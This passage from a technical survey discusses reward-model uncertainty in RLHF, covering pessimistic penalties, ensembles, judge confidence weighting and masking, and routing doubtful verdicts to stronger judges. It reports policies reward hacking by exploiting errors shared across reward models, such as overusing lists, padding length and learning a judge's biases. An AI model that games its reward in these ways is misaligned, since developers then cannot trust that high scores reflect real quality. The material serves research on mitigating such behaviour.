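Gupta and Joshi describe methods that instead use the error rates to correct the policy's updates. The first needs both rates and becomes noisy when the judge is barely better than chance. The second needs only the share of right answers that the judge rejects, which a developer can estimate by sending about a tenth of the rejections to a second judge. In one experiment with a judge that rejected right answers because of their format, the second method raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. It failed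 when the wrong labels followed the policy's own mistakes, even with the exact error rates. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method against wrong answers that a policy could learn to exploit.

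## Lowering rewards where the reward model is uncertain

A developer can estimate how uncertain each reward is and lower the uncertain ones. This method, called pessimism, steers the policy towards responses whose high rewards are well supported. It needs no new labels, whereas correcting a judge takes labels on responses like the ones the policy currently writes. Researchers developed pessimism for reward models trained on preference labels, which can come from people or from a judge.

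### The argument for pessimism

All reward estimates contain errors, some of them random. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, gave one reward model ten output layers and trained them on the same preference data. The ten scores for a response typically had a standard deviation of about 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 2-point gap between two responses raises the predicted probability of preferring the higher-scoring one from 50% to 88%. The gap between the better and the worse response in a pair also varied across layers, so the layers' scores differed by more than a constant.

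Optimisation favours responses whose scores happen to have positive errors. Suppose 16 responses are equally good, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score is too high by 1.77 points on average. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it is too high by 0.88 points, so the overestimate grows with the uncertainty.

The same thing happens in training with a KL penalty. Let v be the variance of the error. The optimal policy multiplies a response's probability by exp(error/β), and for normally distributed errors this factor averages

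E[exp(error/β)] = exp(v/(2β²))

If the reward model's errors are normally distributed with mean zero and variance v, and β is the weight on the KL penalty, the optimal policy favors uncertain responses as if they earned an extra reward of v/(2β). For example, suppose half of the starting policy's responses are of a familiar kind, with an error standard deviation of 0.2, and half are of an unfamiliar kind, with a standard deviation of 1. If all the responses are equally good and β is 0.5, the optimal policy writes the unfamiliar kind 87% of the time. Subtracting v/(2β) from each response's score, using that response's own v, restores the even split.

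In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) simulated a choice between three responses, of which the worst had the most uncertain score. Policies that ignored the uncertainty did worse than choosing at random in 39% of the simulations, compared with 0.15% for policies that allowed for it. This result depends on the setup, because allowing for uncertainty would have lowered the reward if the best response's score had been the most uncertain.

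### The optimizer's curse

In 2006, the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this selection effect the optimizer's curse. Their remedy was to correct the estimates themselves with Bayesian methods. Suppose the true rewards of the possible responses have mean m and variance w, and a score s contains an error with variance v. If both are normally distributed, the responses with that score have an average true reward of

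m + (s − m) · w / (w + v)

This is the posterior mean, the best estimate after seeing the score. If m is 0 and w is 1, a score of 2 with an error variance of 3 becomes 0.5, and a score of 1 with an error variance of 0.25 becomes 0.8, so the second response is the better choice despite its lower score. A developer who picks the highest posterior mean will not be disappointed on average, because the estimate accounts for the chance that a high score is luck.

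One objection to pessimism is that the usual objective depends on the reward only through its expected value. If the posterior means are right, the remaining uncertainty doesn't change the best policy, and a further penalty can only make the policy worse. The Bayesian correction and the penalty also treat low scores differently. For a score of −2 with an error variance of 3, the Bayesian correction raises the score to its posterior mean of −0.5, while the penalty at β = 1 lowers it to −3.5.

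The objection is sound, but few reward models provide the posterior distribution it requires. Training determines a reward model's scores only for responses like those in its training data. For very different responses, the right estimate depends on prior assumptions, such as that most strange text is bad. Penalizing uncertainty is a rough way to add that assumption to a model that lacks it. Even with correct estimates, some developers might accept a lower average reward in return for a smaller risk that training makes the policy worse.

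### When people are truly split

Suppose half of all readers rate a poem 10 and the other half rate it 4, while everyone rates a second poem 6.8. With thousands of ratings for each, the developer knows the averages, 7 and 6.8, almost exactly. Pessimism isn't needed to guard against optimisation selecting errors, because there is almost no error to select, or to correct a bad posterior, because the posterior mean is right. But the first poem's ratings have a variance of 9, so a penalty of 0.05 times the variance lowers its reward to 6.55, below the second poem's 6.8, and the policy learns to write the blander poem.

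A developer might want this outcome, for instance to avoid advice that a minority finds offensive. That would be a decision about whose preferences count, and it needs its own justification. A penalty meant to correct errors should cover only epistemic uncertainty, the part of the uncertainty that more data could reduce.

Some methods mix the judge's uncertainty with disagreement among people. Banerjee and colleagues asked language models to rate a text's beauty with a range, and to widen the range if people were likely to disagree strongly. They then treated a wide range as a sign of an unreliable reward, although a judge could be quite sure that a text divides people.

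### Estimating the uncertainty

The most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty is to use an ensemble, a set of reward models trained on the same task with different random choices, such as the order of the data. The average of their scores is the reward, and the variance measures the uncertainty. Training several full models takes a lot of compute, so many researchers train one large model and vary only small parts of it, such as the output layer or LoRA adapters (small sets of extra weights). Monte Carlo dropout uses even less compute. It scores the response several times with a single network, switching off different random parts each time.

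Two reward models in an ensemble can agree on every preference while one scores every response 5 points higher, because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. Their scores then have a variance of 6.25 despite this agreement, and the minimum always comes from the same model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevented this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small penalty on (r_chosen + r_rejected)², which pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

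A Bayesian last layer needs only one model. It keeps the large network fixed and computes the reward as θ·z, where z is the list of numbers with which the network represents the prompt and response, and θ is a list of weights. The method starts with a normal distribution over θ and narrows it with each labelled pair. In a simplified version, the standard deviation of the reward is

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = Σ (z_chosen − z_rejected)(z_chosen − z_rejected)ᵀ + λI

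The matrix H records how much the training pairs differed in each direction, and λ, the strength of the prior, keeps the uncertainty finite where they did not differ. With λ at 1, the standard deviation per unit is 0.1 in a direction where the squared differences add up to 99, and 1 in a direction where the pairs did not differ. The method can't detect a flaw that the network doesn't represent in z.

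Other reward models output a distribution directly, as a mean and a variance or as a set of quantiles. If such a model is trained on people's votes, much of the spread it predicts may be real disagreement between people, so penalising it would repeat the mistake with the two poems.

### From a spread of scores to one reward

Training needs a single number for each response. Hahami and colleagues derive one by imagining an adversary who wants the reward to be low. The reward model supplies a distribution p over the possible rewards of a response. The adversary may replace it with another distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence between them. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

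minimum over Q of E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p)

The solution uses the same rearrangement that gave the optimal policy. Let Q* be the distribution proportional to p(r) · exp(−r/β). Then

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

The adversary affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when Q equals Q*. The effective reward is therefore

r̃ = −β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

When β is very large, the adversary can't change anything and r̃ is the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary puts all the probability on the worst case and r̃ becomes the minimum. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v, the formula gives exactly μ − v/(2β), which subtracts the same penalty that removed the hidden bonus above.

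Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −1. The mean score is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44.

| β | Exact effective reward | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −2.2 |
| 0.05 | −0.92 | −13.0 |

At β = 1, the two dissenting models carry 83% of the weight in the adversary's distribution. If all ten models gave a second response 0.5, the exact formula would rank it above the first, while both the mean and the normal approximation would rank it below. The approximation penalises the first response too little because it ignores the skew in the scores. At β = 0.2 it penalises the first response too much, giving it −2.2 although no model scored it below −1.

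Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, because a few models give little information about the shape of the distribution beyond its mean and variance. Even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71% of the true value when there are five models. If only one reward model in five would detect a certain flaw, an ensemble of five has a 33% chance of containing none that do, and then neither formula applies a penalty.

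Setting the penalty to v/(2β) can make it absurdly large at the small values of β common in practice, though it appears to save the developer from tuning it. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained with β at 0.001, at which the formula would multiply the variance by 500. If a judge's probability had a standard deviation of 0.1, the penalty would be 5, on a reward that runs from 0 to 1. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same β to set how strongly to penalize moving the policy and how much to distrust the reward, but they acknowledge that the two need not match.

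They also derive an optimistic version:

r̃ = β · log E_p[exp(r/β)]

It is never below the mean, and for the ten models at β = 1 it is 1.79. It comes from treating exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal and averaging that probability over the possible rewards. This assumes that the distribution p can be trusted and that exp(r/β), which gives high rewards extra weight, is the right quantity to average. Under the ordinary objective of a high expected reward, the mean would be the correct choice instead of either version. Raising uncertain rewards makes more sense for exploration, when the developer will label the resulting responses and retrain the reward model.

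### What ensembles fix

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) report the most favourable evidence in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained ensembles of five reward models that differed only in the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the data. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied both the training labels and the true reward. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels at random. They compared single reward models with the ensemble's mean, its minimum, and its mean minus a multiple of its variance.

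In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, all three ensemble methods (taking the mean reward, taking the minimum, and penalising variance) raised the final true reward over that of a single reward model, by about 30% when the labels were correct and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, the true reward still peaked and then fell under the mean, but not under the minimum or the variance penalty. In reinforcement learning with PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a β of 0.01 prevented it without visibly reducing performance. A single reward model needed a β of 0.2, which also limited the improvement.

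Coste and colleagues used a variance weight of 0.1 in one PPO experiment. This penalty worked despite being far weaker than the theoretical penalty v/(2β), which gives the variance v a weight of 50 at β = 0.01. They also found that performance was similar across most reasonable weights, and that using five ensemble members instead of four helped little.

Their design suited ensembles because the reversed labels were random. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences for two of their three tasks and got less encouraging results. They pretrained five T5 language models of each size with different random seeds, then turned each into a reward model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they gave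 their highest scores to different responses more than half the time.

For summaries of Reddit posts, they measured how often a larger reward model scored the response chosen by best-of-n sampling above one from the starting policy. The rate was 85.3% for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately. The plain mean usually did about as well as any other way of combining the scores, and the minimum did worse. Most of the gain therefore came from averaging, which applies no penalty for uncertainty. Coste and colleagues' results with noisy labels remain the better evidence for the penalty.

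Models trained with reinforcement learning still exploited errors that all the ensemble's members shared. In one experiment, the share of a chat assistant's answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Lists were no more common among the preferred answers than among the rejected ones, so the reward models had not simply copied a preference in the labels. In summarization, training on human preferences doubled the length of the summaries, while rewarding factual accuracy made them shorter and led the model to omit numbers, which left fewer chances for error.

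In these cases the reward models agreed with each other, so a variance penalty had no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles are good at showing uncertainty about close calls but underestimate it for text far from the training data, which optimisation pushes the policy to produce. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches the same conclusion mathematically, proving that if the members share a bias, a larger ensemble leads to the policy that is best for the biased average reward.

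### Other ways to use the uncertainty

Banerjee and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and multiply each response's contribution to the KL penalty by the variance of its score. The penalty for making a response more likely therefore grows with the uncertainty of its score. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 80 times with this method and 80 times with ordinary PPO. An ensemble of ten reward models supplied the rewards, and a larger reward model's score counted as the true reward. With their method, 5% of the policies ended up worse than the starting model, compared with 29% with ordinary PPO. The average true reward was about the same (0.34 against 0.31).

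In the earlier study by Banerjee and Gopalan, ordinary training raised the model's average true reward from 0.19 to 0.34. The cautious method raised it only to 0.22, although its results varied less between runs. So it is unclear how much reward a developer gives up for the lower risk.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested the method with AI judges as the source of rewards. It reduced the share of Mistral-7B policies that ended up worse than the starting model from 36% to 7% with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, but only from 48% to 41% with Gemini 1.5 Flash. However, these judges gave a range for each text, and the researchers drew the training reward at random from that range and defined its midpoint as the true reward. The judges were therefore right on average by definition, and the method only had to deal with noise of a known size.

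Adversarial training applies the pessimistic idea to the whole reward function. The developer works out a set of reward functions compatible with the data and trains the policy to do well under the worst of them. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) combines this with an uncertainty estimate that needs little computation and works with an already trained reward model. It avoids ensembles because they need extra memory and computing power even when their members are small adapters. Eisenstein and colleagues object that such sets cover only the uncertainty from having a limited number of labelled pairs and leave out errors in how the pretrained network represents text.

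Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reports much larger gains, but none of the experiments involved a language model. They used small grid worlds and simulated walking robots. In the grid worlds, an agent had to reach a goal without stopping at "trap" squares that paid a misleading reward. The method divides the estimated value of an action by

1 + λ(α · σ_m + β · σ_h)

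where σ_m is the disagreement in an ensemble of value estimates, σ_h is the disagreement between three simulated annotators, and the other symbols are fixed weights (β is not the KL coefficient here). On the largest grid, visits to traps fell by 93.6%.

The annotators made this easier. One of them gave ratings with a standard deviation of 1.0 on the traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so the annotators disagreed more on the traps by design. Without the annotators' disagreement, the method still reduced visits to the traps from 16 to 4 on a smaller grid, which is better evidence for the ensemble. Singha defines the "alignment gap" as the observed return minus the true return. These were 9.1 and −4.0, so the gap should be 13.1, but Singha reports 3.2, which makes some of the results hard to interpret. The formula would also need changes for language models, because reward models often give negative scores,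 and dividing a negative score by a larger number raises it.

### Which uncertainty estimates are any good

*RewardUQ* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, compared four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty: ensembles of small output networks, ensembles of LoRA adapters, Monte Carlo dropout and a Bayesian last layer. It built the reward models on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, trained them on three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench. A prediction counted as confident if the ranges for the two responses' rewards did not overlap. The main score rose with confident correct predictions and fell with confident wrong ones.

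The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of output networks on one dataset. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of uncertainty estimate. Methods that keep the large network fixed did much better when that network had already been trained on millions of preference pairs than when it was a general language model, as in most earlier studies. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the study attributes to their greater overconfidence.

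All four methods predicted preferences with an ECE below 0.1, and their upper and lower bounds had an error below 0.01. This second measure only counts cases where the observed frequency falls outside the bounds, so very wide bounds would have zero error. The study trained no policies and tested the methods on RewardBench's fixed responses, so the results don't show whether the estimates would stay reliable on text from a policy trained to score highly.

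### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

A uniform error in the uncertainty estimate does little harm if the developer tunes the penalty. If an ensemble's standard deviation is half the true value everywhere, its variance is a quarter of the true value, and quadrupling the penalty's weight corrects for this. GRPO also cancels any penalty that is the same for all the responses to a prompt. Pessimism therefore works only if, among responses to the same prompt, the estimate is higher for those that are more uncertain.

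Errors in the variance estimates that differ between responses bring back the original problem. A policy that maximises the mean minus a penalty will favour responses with overestimated means, but also those with underestimated variances. Suppose two equally good responses each have an average score of 1 and a true variance of 1. A five-model ensemble could easily estimate their variances as 0.3 and 1.7. At β = 1 their effective rewards are 0.85 and 0.15, so the optimal policy favours the first response by a factor of two only because of estimation error. Overestimating variance also causes problems, because an estimate that treats everything unusual as uncertain will discourage good answers that happen to be original.

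The judge's calibration also affects the penalty. If overconfident labels make every reward model's scores three times too large, the mean triples but the variance grows ninefold, so a penalty with a fixed weight becomes three times as strong relative to the reward. An overconfident judge can therefore make the policy avoid responses with uncertain rewards more than it should.

### Whether reward models can reveal their judge's errors

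When all the reward models in an ensemble learn from the same judge, each one's score has three parts:

score = true reward + judge's systematic error + reward model's own error

The variance between models reflects only the last part. The judge's systematic error is the same in every model's score, so it shifts the average but not the variance. More labels reduce the variance but not this error. An ensemble trained on the verdicts of Qian's judge would learn to score short essays higher, and its members would probably agree most firmly when the essays differed most in length.

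Reward models can still reveal where a judge is inconsistent. If the judge prefers the more accurate answer in 95 of 100 similar pairs and the less accurate one in the other five, a reward model will learn the general pattern and its predictions will contradict those five labels, which a developer could then have checked. High variance can also show that a new response is unlike anything the judge has compared, which is a good reason to have the judge evaluate it. But the new verdict only adds data about what the judge prefers. To find out whether the judge is right, the developer needs an answer key, a person or another judge that makes different mistakes.

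## Weighting, discarding or re-judging doubtful verdicts

A pessimistic penalty, like the one Hahami and colleagues recommend, lowers a response's reward when the verdict is doubtful. A developer can instead limit how far a doubtful verdict moves the policy. Suppose four responses score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the advantage of one doubtful response under each approach.

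| | Doubtful response scored 0.9 | Doubtful response scored 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Penalty of 0.5 on the reward | −0.08 | −0.58 |
| Weight of 0.2 on the advantage | 0.06 | −0.04 |

The penalty treats a doubtful response as bad, while the weight treats it as close to the group's average. If the policy has found a way to fool the judge, its doubtful responses are probably worse than average, so the penalty is more appropriate. If two judges merely read a rubric differently, a score near the average is more plausible.

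### How much the choice of judge matters

In *Judging the Judges*, an October 2026 study from UC Berkeley, Liu, Harrington and colleagues first measured how much the trained policy depends on the choice of judge. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on medical questions, using the same rubrics and a different judge each time. The table gives the policies' scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions.

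| Judge during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.257 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |

The worst judge produced about half the improvement of the best. The judges also had different strengths. For example, training on DeepSeek's ratings helped most with emergency referrals, while training on GPT-4o-mini's helped most with hedging.

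More accurate verdicts don't always produce a better policy. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen policies with judges of 3 and 20 billion parameters. When the judges marked each criterion true or false, the larger judge raised one policy's scores by 1 to 3 points on four tests, but changed the other's by less than a point. When the larger judge rated criteria from 0 to 10 instead, it agreed less often with a panel of stronger models, but the ratings led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons. They produced fewer ties, so GRPO had more differences to learn from. Several of these gains were within the variation between repeated runs.

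### Confidence weights and a disagreement mask

Liu and colleagues' own method, RaRE ("Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles"), uses two judges and two mechanisms. Each judge reads the rubric and rates the response from 1 to 5. As Lee and colleagues did for direct RLAIF, RaRE takes the average E of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability p(k) that the judge gives each rating k. It also computes a variance V and a weight c for each judge:

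V = Σ (k − E)² · p(k)

c = 1 / (1 + V)

The reward is the weighted mean of the two average ratings, divided by 5. Suppose one judge puts 90% on a rating of 4 and 10% on 5, and the other puts 50% on 2 and 50% on 4. Their average ratings are 4.1 and 3, and their weights are 0.92 and 0.5. The weighted mean is 3.71, compared with 3.55 for a plain average.

The second mechanism is a mask, which applies when the two average ratings differ by more than 1.2 points. RaRE replaces the response's reward with the average reward of the unmasked responses in its group. The masked response then has an advantage of zero, and its disputed score doesn't shift the average for the others.

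| Judges | Rating used | No mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average of whole numbers | 0.307 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Plain average of whole numbers | – | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Confidence-weighted | 0.330 | 0.364 |

Plain averaging of Gemini and DeepSeek gave a result between those of the two judges alone. Masking about 5% of the responses raised the result above both. Confidence weighting without the mask scored slightly below both of its judges, but combining it with the mask gave the best result, 0.364.

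The mask was less reliable on its own than the first row suggests. With whole-number ratings from DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, the masked policy did worse than a policy trained with either judge alone. In another test, GPT-4o-mini supplied the whole reward and DeepSeek only helped decide which responses to mask. That policy scored 0.342, compared with 0.339 without the mask.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, RaRE scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406. These are averages over five training runs, and the difference is not statistically significant.

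### How firm the gains are

GPT-4o-mini was a training judge and also graded the HealthBench answers, so a policy could have scored higher by learning its biases. Liu and colleagues therefore regraded the same answers with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family. RaRE still scored highest, at 0.355, compared with 0.332 for DeepSeek alone. But the masked average of Gemini and DeepSeek fell to 0.322, below DeepSeek alone, so its apparent advantage over a single judge depended on which model graded the answers.

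Variation between training runs is a bigger concern. The published intervals for HealthBench reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. The runs with Gemini and DeepSeek used whole-number ratings from 1 to 10, and Liu and colleagues define the mask's threshold as a fraction of that nine-point range. Thresholds of 0.25 and 0.30 come to 2.25 and 2.7 points, so both should mask gaps of three points or more. Yet the runs at these two thresholds scored 0.301 and 0.330 on a subset of 1,000 questions. If they applied the same rule, chance alone produced this difference of 0.029, which is larger than RaRE's lead of 0.025 over the best single judge.

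### When the more confident judge is wrong

Confidence weighting gives too much weight to an overconfident judge. If two judges make independent errors, the best weight for each is one divided by the variance of its actual errors. RaRE instead uses the variance that the judge's own probabilities imply. Suppose judge A's probabilities imply a variance of 0.05 but its errors have a variance of 1, while judge B's correctly imply 0.5. RaRE then gives A ten times B's weight, when A should get half of B's weight.

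| Weighting | Judge A's share | Error variance of the combined rating |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 33% | 0.33 |
| Plain average | 50% | 0.38 |
| RaRE, 1/(1 + V) | 59% | 0.43 |
| Without the added 1, 1/V | 91% | 0.83 |

Here the weighting does worse than a plain average. The 1 in the denominator limits the damage. V can't exceed 4 on a five-point scale, so neither judge can outweigh the other by more than five to one. Recalibrating both judges first would address the cause, but that requires labels.

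The problem appears in one of Liu and colleagues' own cases, where a question asked whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required a clear statement that they should not, but the response argued that they could. GPT-4o-mini rated the response 4.99, and a newer DeepSeek model rated it 1.96. An average rating of 4.99 leaves almost no room for variance, so GPT-4o-mini would get about half the weight or more, and the combined rating would be about 3.5 or higher. The mask removes this response from training.

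The weights can also turn a harmless difference in leniency between judges into noise. In the runs behind this case, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating for 99.6% of the masked responses. GRPO cancels a constant difference in leniency if every response gets the same mix of judges, but confidence weights vary the mix. Suppose the lenient judge gives two equally good responses 4.5 and the strict one gives both 3.5. If the lenient judge has twice the strict one's weight on the first response and half the strict one's weight on the second, the combined ratings are 4.17 and 3.83, and training favours the first. Subtracting each judge's own group average before combining the ratings would prevent this, but RaRE doesn't include that step.

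This may help explain why a variant that always used the more confident judge's rating scored only 0.198 on the 1,000-question subset, below the untrained model's 0.266. Another possible explanation is that answers in that test were limited to 1,024 tokens. This limit lowered the score of the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b, whose answers were nearly all too long, by about 11 points.

The mask catches an overconfident judge only if the other judge disagrees. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate logically, taking the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The models' errors overlapped so much that their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time.

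### Turning a prediction interval into a weight

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) presents UARM, a method that needs only one reward model. The model is trained on responses with numerical ratings and predicts a series of quantiles, such as the values that the rating should fall below 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. The median serves as the reward. UARM then uses held-out ratings to find how many adjacent bands between quantiles it takes to cover 90% of them. The prediction interval for a new response is the narrowest run of that many bands.

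The width W of the interval becomes an estimate of the noise in that response's reward:

n_i = (W_i / 1.645)²

UARM subtracts the average noise from the variance of the group's rewards. What remains, S, is the estimated variance of true quality, with a floor just above zero. The new advantage is

A_i = S / (S + n_i) · (r_i − mean) / √S

The first factor is the one from Smith and Winkler's correction for the optimizer's curse, which pulls noisy rewards towards the average.

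Pan and colleagues give the example of four responses to a request for a brief tip. A concise, useful one scores 8 and a long, padded one scores 20. The group's average is 9, so ordinary GRPO gives the useful response an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one 1.66. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the padded response and 2 for the others, UARM cuts the padded response's advantage to 0.38. But the useful response gets −0.20, because the inflated score still counts in full towards the average. RaRE's mask would remove the padded response from the average, lowering it to 5.3, and training would then make the useful response more likely.

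The formula also appears to overestimate the noise. A normal distribution's 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so dividing the full width by 1.645 doubles the standard deviation and quadruples the variance. The average noise estimate may then exceed the group's total variance, which would put S close to zero, and the policy would learn almost nothing from that prompt.

In their experiments, Pan and colleagues tested only how well the intervals identify accurate rewards. They measured R², the share of the variation in ratings that the rewards explained, for the half of the test responses with the narrowest intervals.

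| Dataset | Random half, ordinary reward model | Best competing method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

The abstract also claims less reward hacking and better alignment, but the paper reports no policy training and leaves it to future work. The coverage guarantee holds only for responses like those in the held-out set, and a policy's responses become less like them as it trains. The interval predicts the rating the labeller would give. If the labeller is an AI judge, a narrow interval means its rating is easy to predict, but that rating can still be wrong, for example if the judge reliably prefers short essays.

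### Sending doubtful pairs to a stronger judge

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, replace doubtful verdicts instead of weakening them. Their cheap judge is a preference model, which reads two responses and predicts the gap between their rewards. They built it from Llama-3.1-8B and 6,766 human comparisons. Like the Bayesian last layer described earlier, its last layer also measures how far a pair lies from the training pairs:

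u = √(1 + λ · φᵀΣφ)

Here φ is the network's features for the pair, Σ has the same role as H⁻¹ did there, and λ is a fixed scale. A familiar pair has a u close to 1. If u is above a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, compares the two responses, and its verdict replaces the original one.

The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge prefers correct content to attractive style.

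| Share of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 achieved 69% of the possible improvement. DeepSeek-R1 takes longer on uncertain pairs, but routing by uncertainty still did better for the same time. On RewardBench, it reached 90.6% in 540 seconds, while random routing reached 89.1% in 541. However, uncertainty is only a rough guide to the preference model's accuracy on a pair. Xu and colleagues report a correlation of only about −0.2 between the two.

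They then trained a policy on 19,456 prompts with four responses each. Each response's advantage was its average predicted gap over the other three, so the method needed no separate scores. On Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended requests, the policy beat a reference model 28.1% of the time without routing, 28.5% with random routing and 29.8% with the most uncertain 18% of pairs routed. Each figure has a margin of about two points, so the better verdicts did not clearly produce a better policy.

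The method assumes that the stronger judge, DeepSeek-R1, is reliable. It converts each of the judge's verdicts into a reward gap of 2, or 0 for a tie. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 2 corresponds to 88% confidence. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 94.0% of RM-Bench's easy comparisons and 78.9% of its hard ones, and those accuracies correspond to gaps of 2.75 and 1.32. The fixed gap is therefore too small for the easy comparisons and too large for the hard ones.

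Routing can also give doubtful pairs more influence than confident ones. If the preference model predicts a gap of 0.3 and DeepSeek-R1 replaces it with 2, the pair has almost seven times as much influence on the policy. The larger gap helps if the new verdict is right but does more harm than the old one if it is wrong. A developer could measure the stronger judge's accuracy on routed pairs and set the gap accordingly. Like an ensemble's variance, the distance estimate can't reveal a bias present throughout the training labels.

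*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, November 2026) also uses the stronger judge's verdicts to improve the weaker judge, an ensemble of reward models. The policy writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each reward model votes for the best one. If the votes are scattered, the stronger judge compares two of the responses. Otherwise, the ensemble labels a pair itself. The ensemble is retrained only on the stronger judge's verdicts, so it can't reinforce its own guesses.

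With Qwen2.5-1.5B as the policy, this method won 15.3% of length-adjusted comparisons on the AlpacaEval benchmark after 31,500 verdicts from the stronger judge. Online DPO, which sent every pair to that judge, won 12.9% after 64,000 verdicts. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, AERO tied with the closest earlier method while using a third fewer verdicts. Sending the judge the same share of prompts, but picking them at random, did worse, so the choice of prompts mattered. However, the stronger judge was a fixed reward model that Singhal and colleagues treated as always right, so the study doesn't test what happens when that judge makes mistakes.

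### What happens to hard and contested cases

| Method | Extra cost | Main assumption | Effect on hard or contested cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence weights | A second judge on every response, with access to token probabilities | The more confident judge is more often right | The more confident judge has more say |
| Disagreement mask | A second judge on every response | The judges make different mistakes | The policy learns nothing from them |
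| UARM | Numerical ratings, some held out; little during training | The ratings are right and the intervals stay accurate | They count for less |
| Routing | A strong judge on some of the pairs | The strong judge is reliable | They can count for more |

Adding a second judge can be cheap. Liu and colleagues paid $4.46 in judge fees for a RaRE run of 6,400 responses, compared with $18.42 for a run that used GPT-4o as the only judge and scored 0.335. Running the two cheap judges one after the other took about twice as long per batch as running one.

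The harm from discarding doubtful verdicts depends on why they are doubtful. If two responses are about equally good, an ideal reward would barely move the policy toward either one, so little is lost. AERO drops any pair for which the ensemble's predictions are close to even, roughly between 29% and 71%, and removing this filter made the results only slightly worse.

If one judge is right and the other wrong, the mask discards useful information. In the bone marrow case, it keeps the policy from learning either GPT-4o-mini's mistake or DeepSeek's correction. Liu and colleagues warn that it could also drop a response in which only one judge noticed a safety problem. Such losses may be larger on difficult subjects. The best threshold in their study masked about 5% of the responses in medicine and 24% in science.

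Datasets built on agreement have the same gap. *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026) presents a model that ranks products for online shoppers, along with a set of preference pairs. The top grade goes to pairs on which judges from three model families all agree, and the paper treats the high discard rate as a sign that products ranked next to each other are often close calls. A training set limited to the top grade would contain few of the choices that shoppers find difficult.

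Close pairs can still be useful if training relies less on the verdict. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined two common preference datasets in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* and found that about half the pairs had AI ratings less than one point apart. DPO did worse on pairs with small gaps than on those with large ones. But using DPO on the clear pairs first, then training the model to imitate the preferred responses in the close ones, beat ordinary DPO on three benchmarks scored by AI judges. Imitation works even if the verdict is wrong, as long as the chosen response is good.

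Disputed responses could also go to a third judge or a person. Masking 5% of the 6,400 responses in a RaRE run would give about 320 to check, and masking 24% would give about 1,540. Liu and colleagues only tried reusing masked responses later in training without a new verdict, which did not help.
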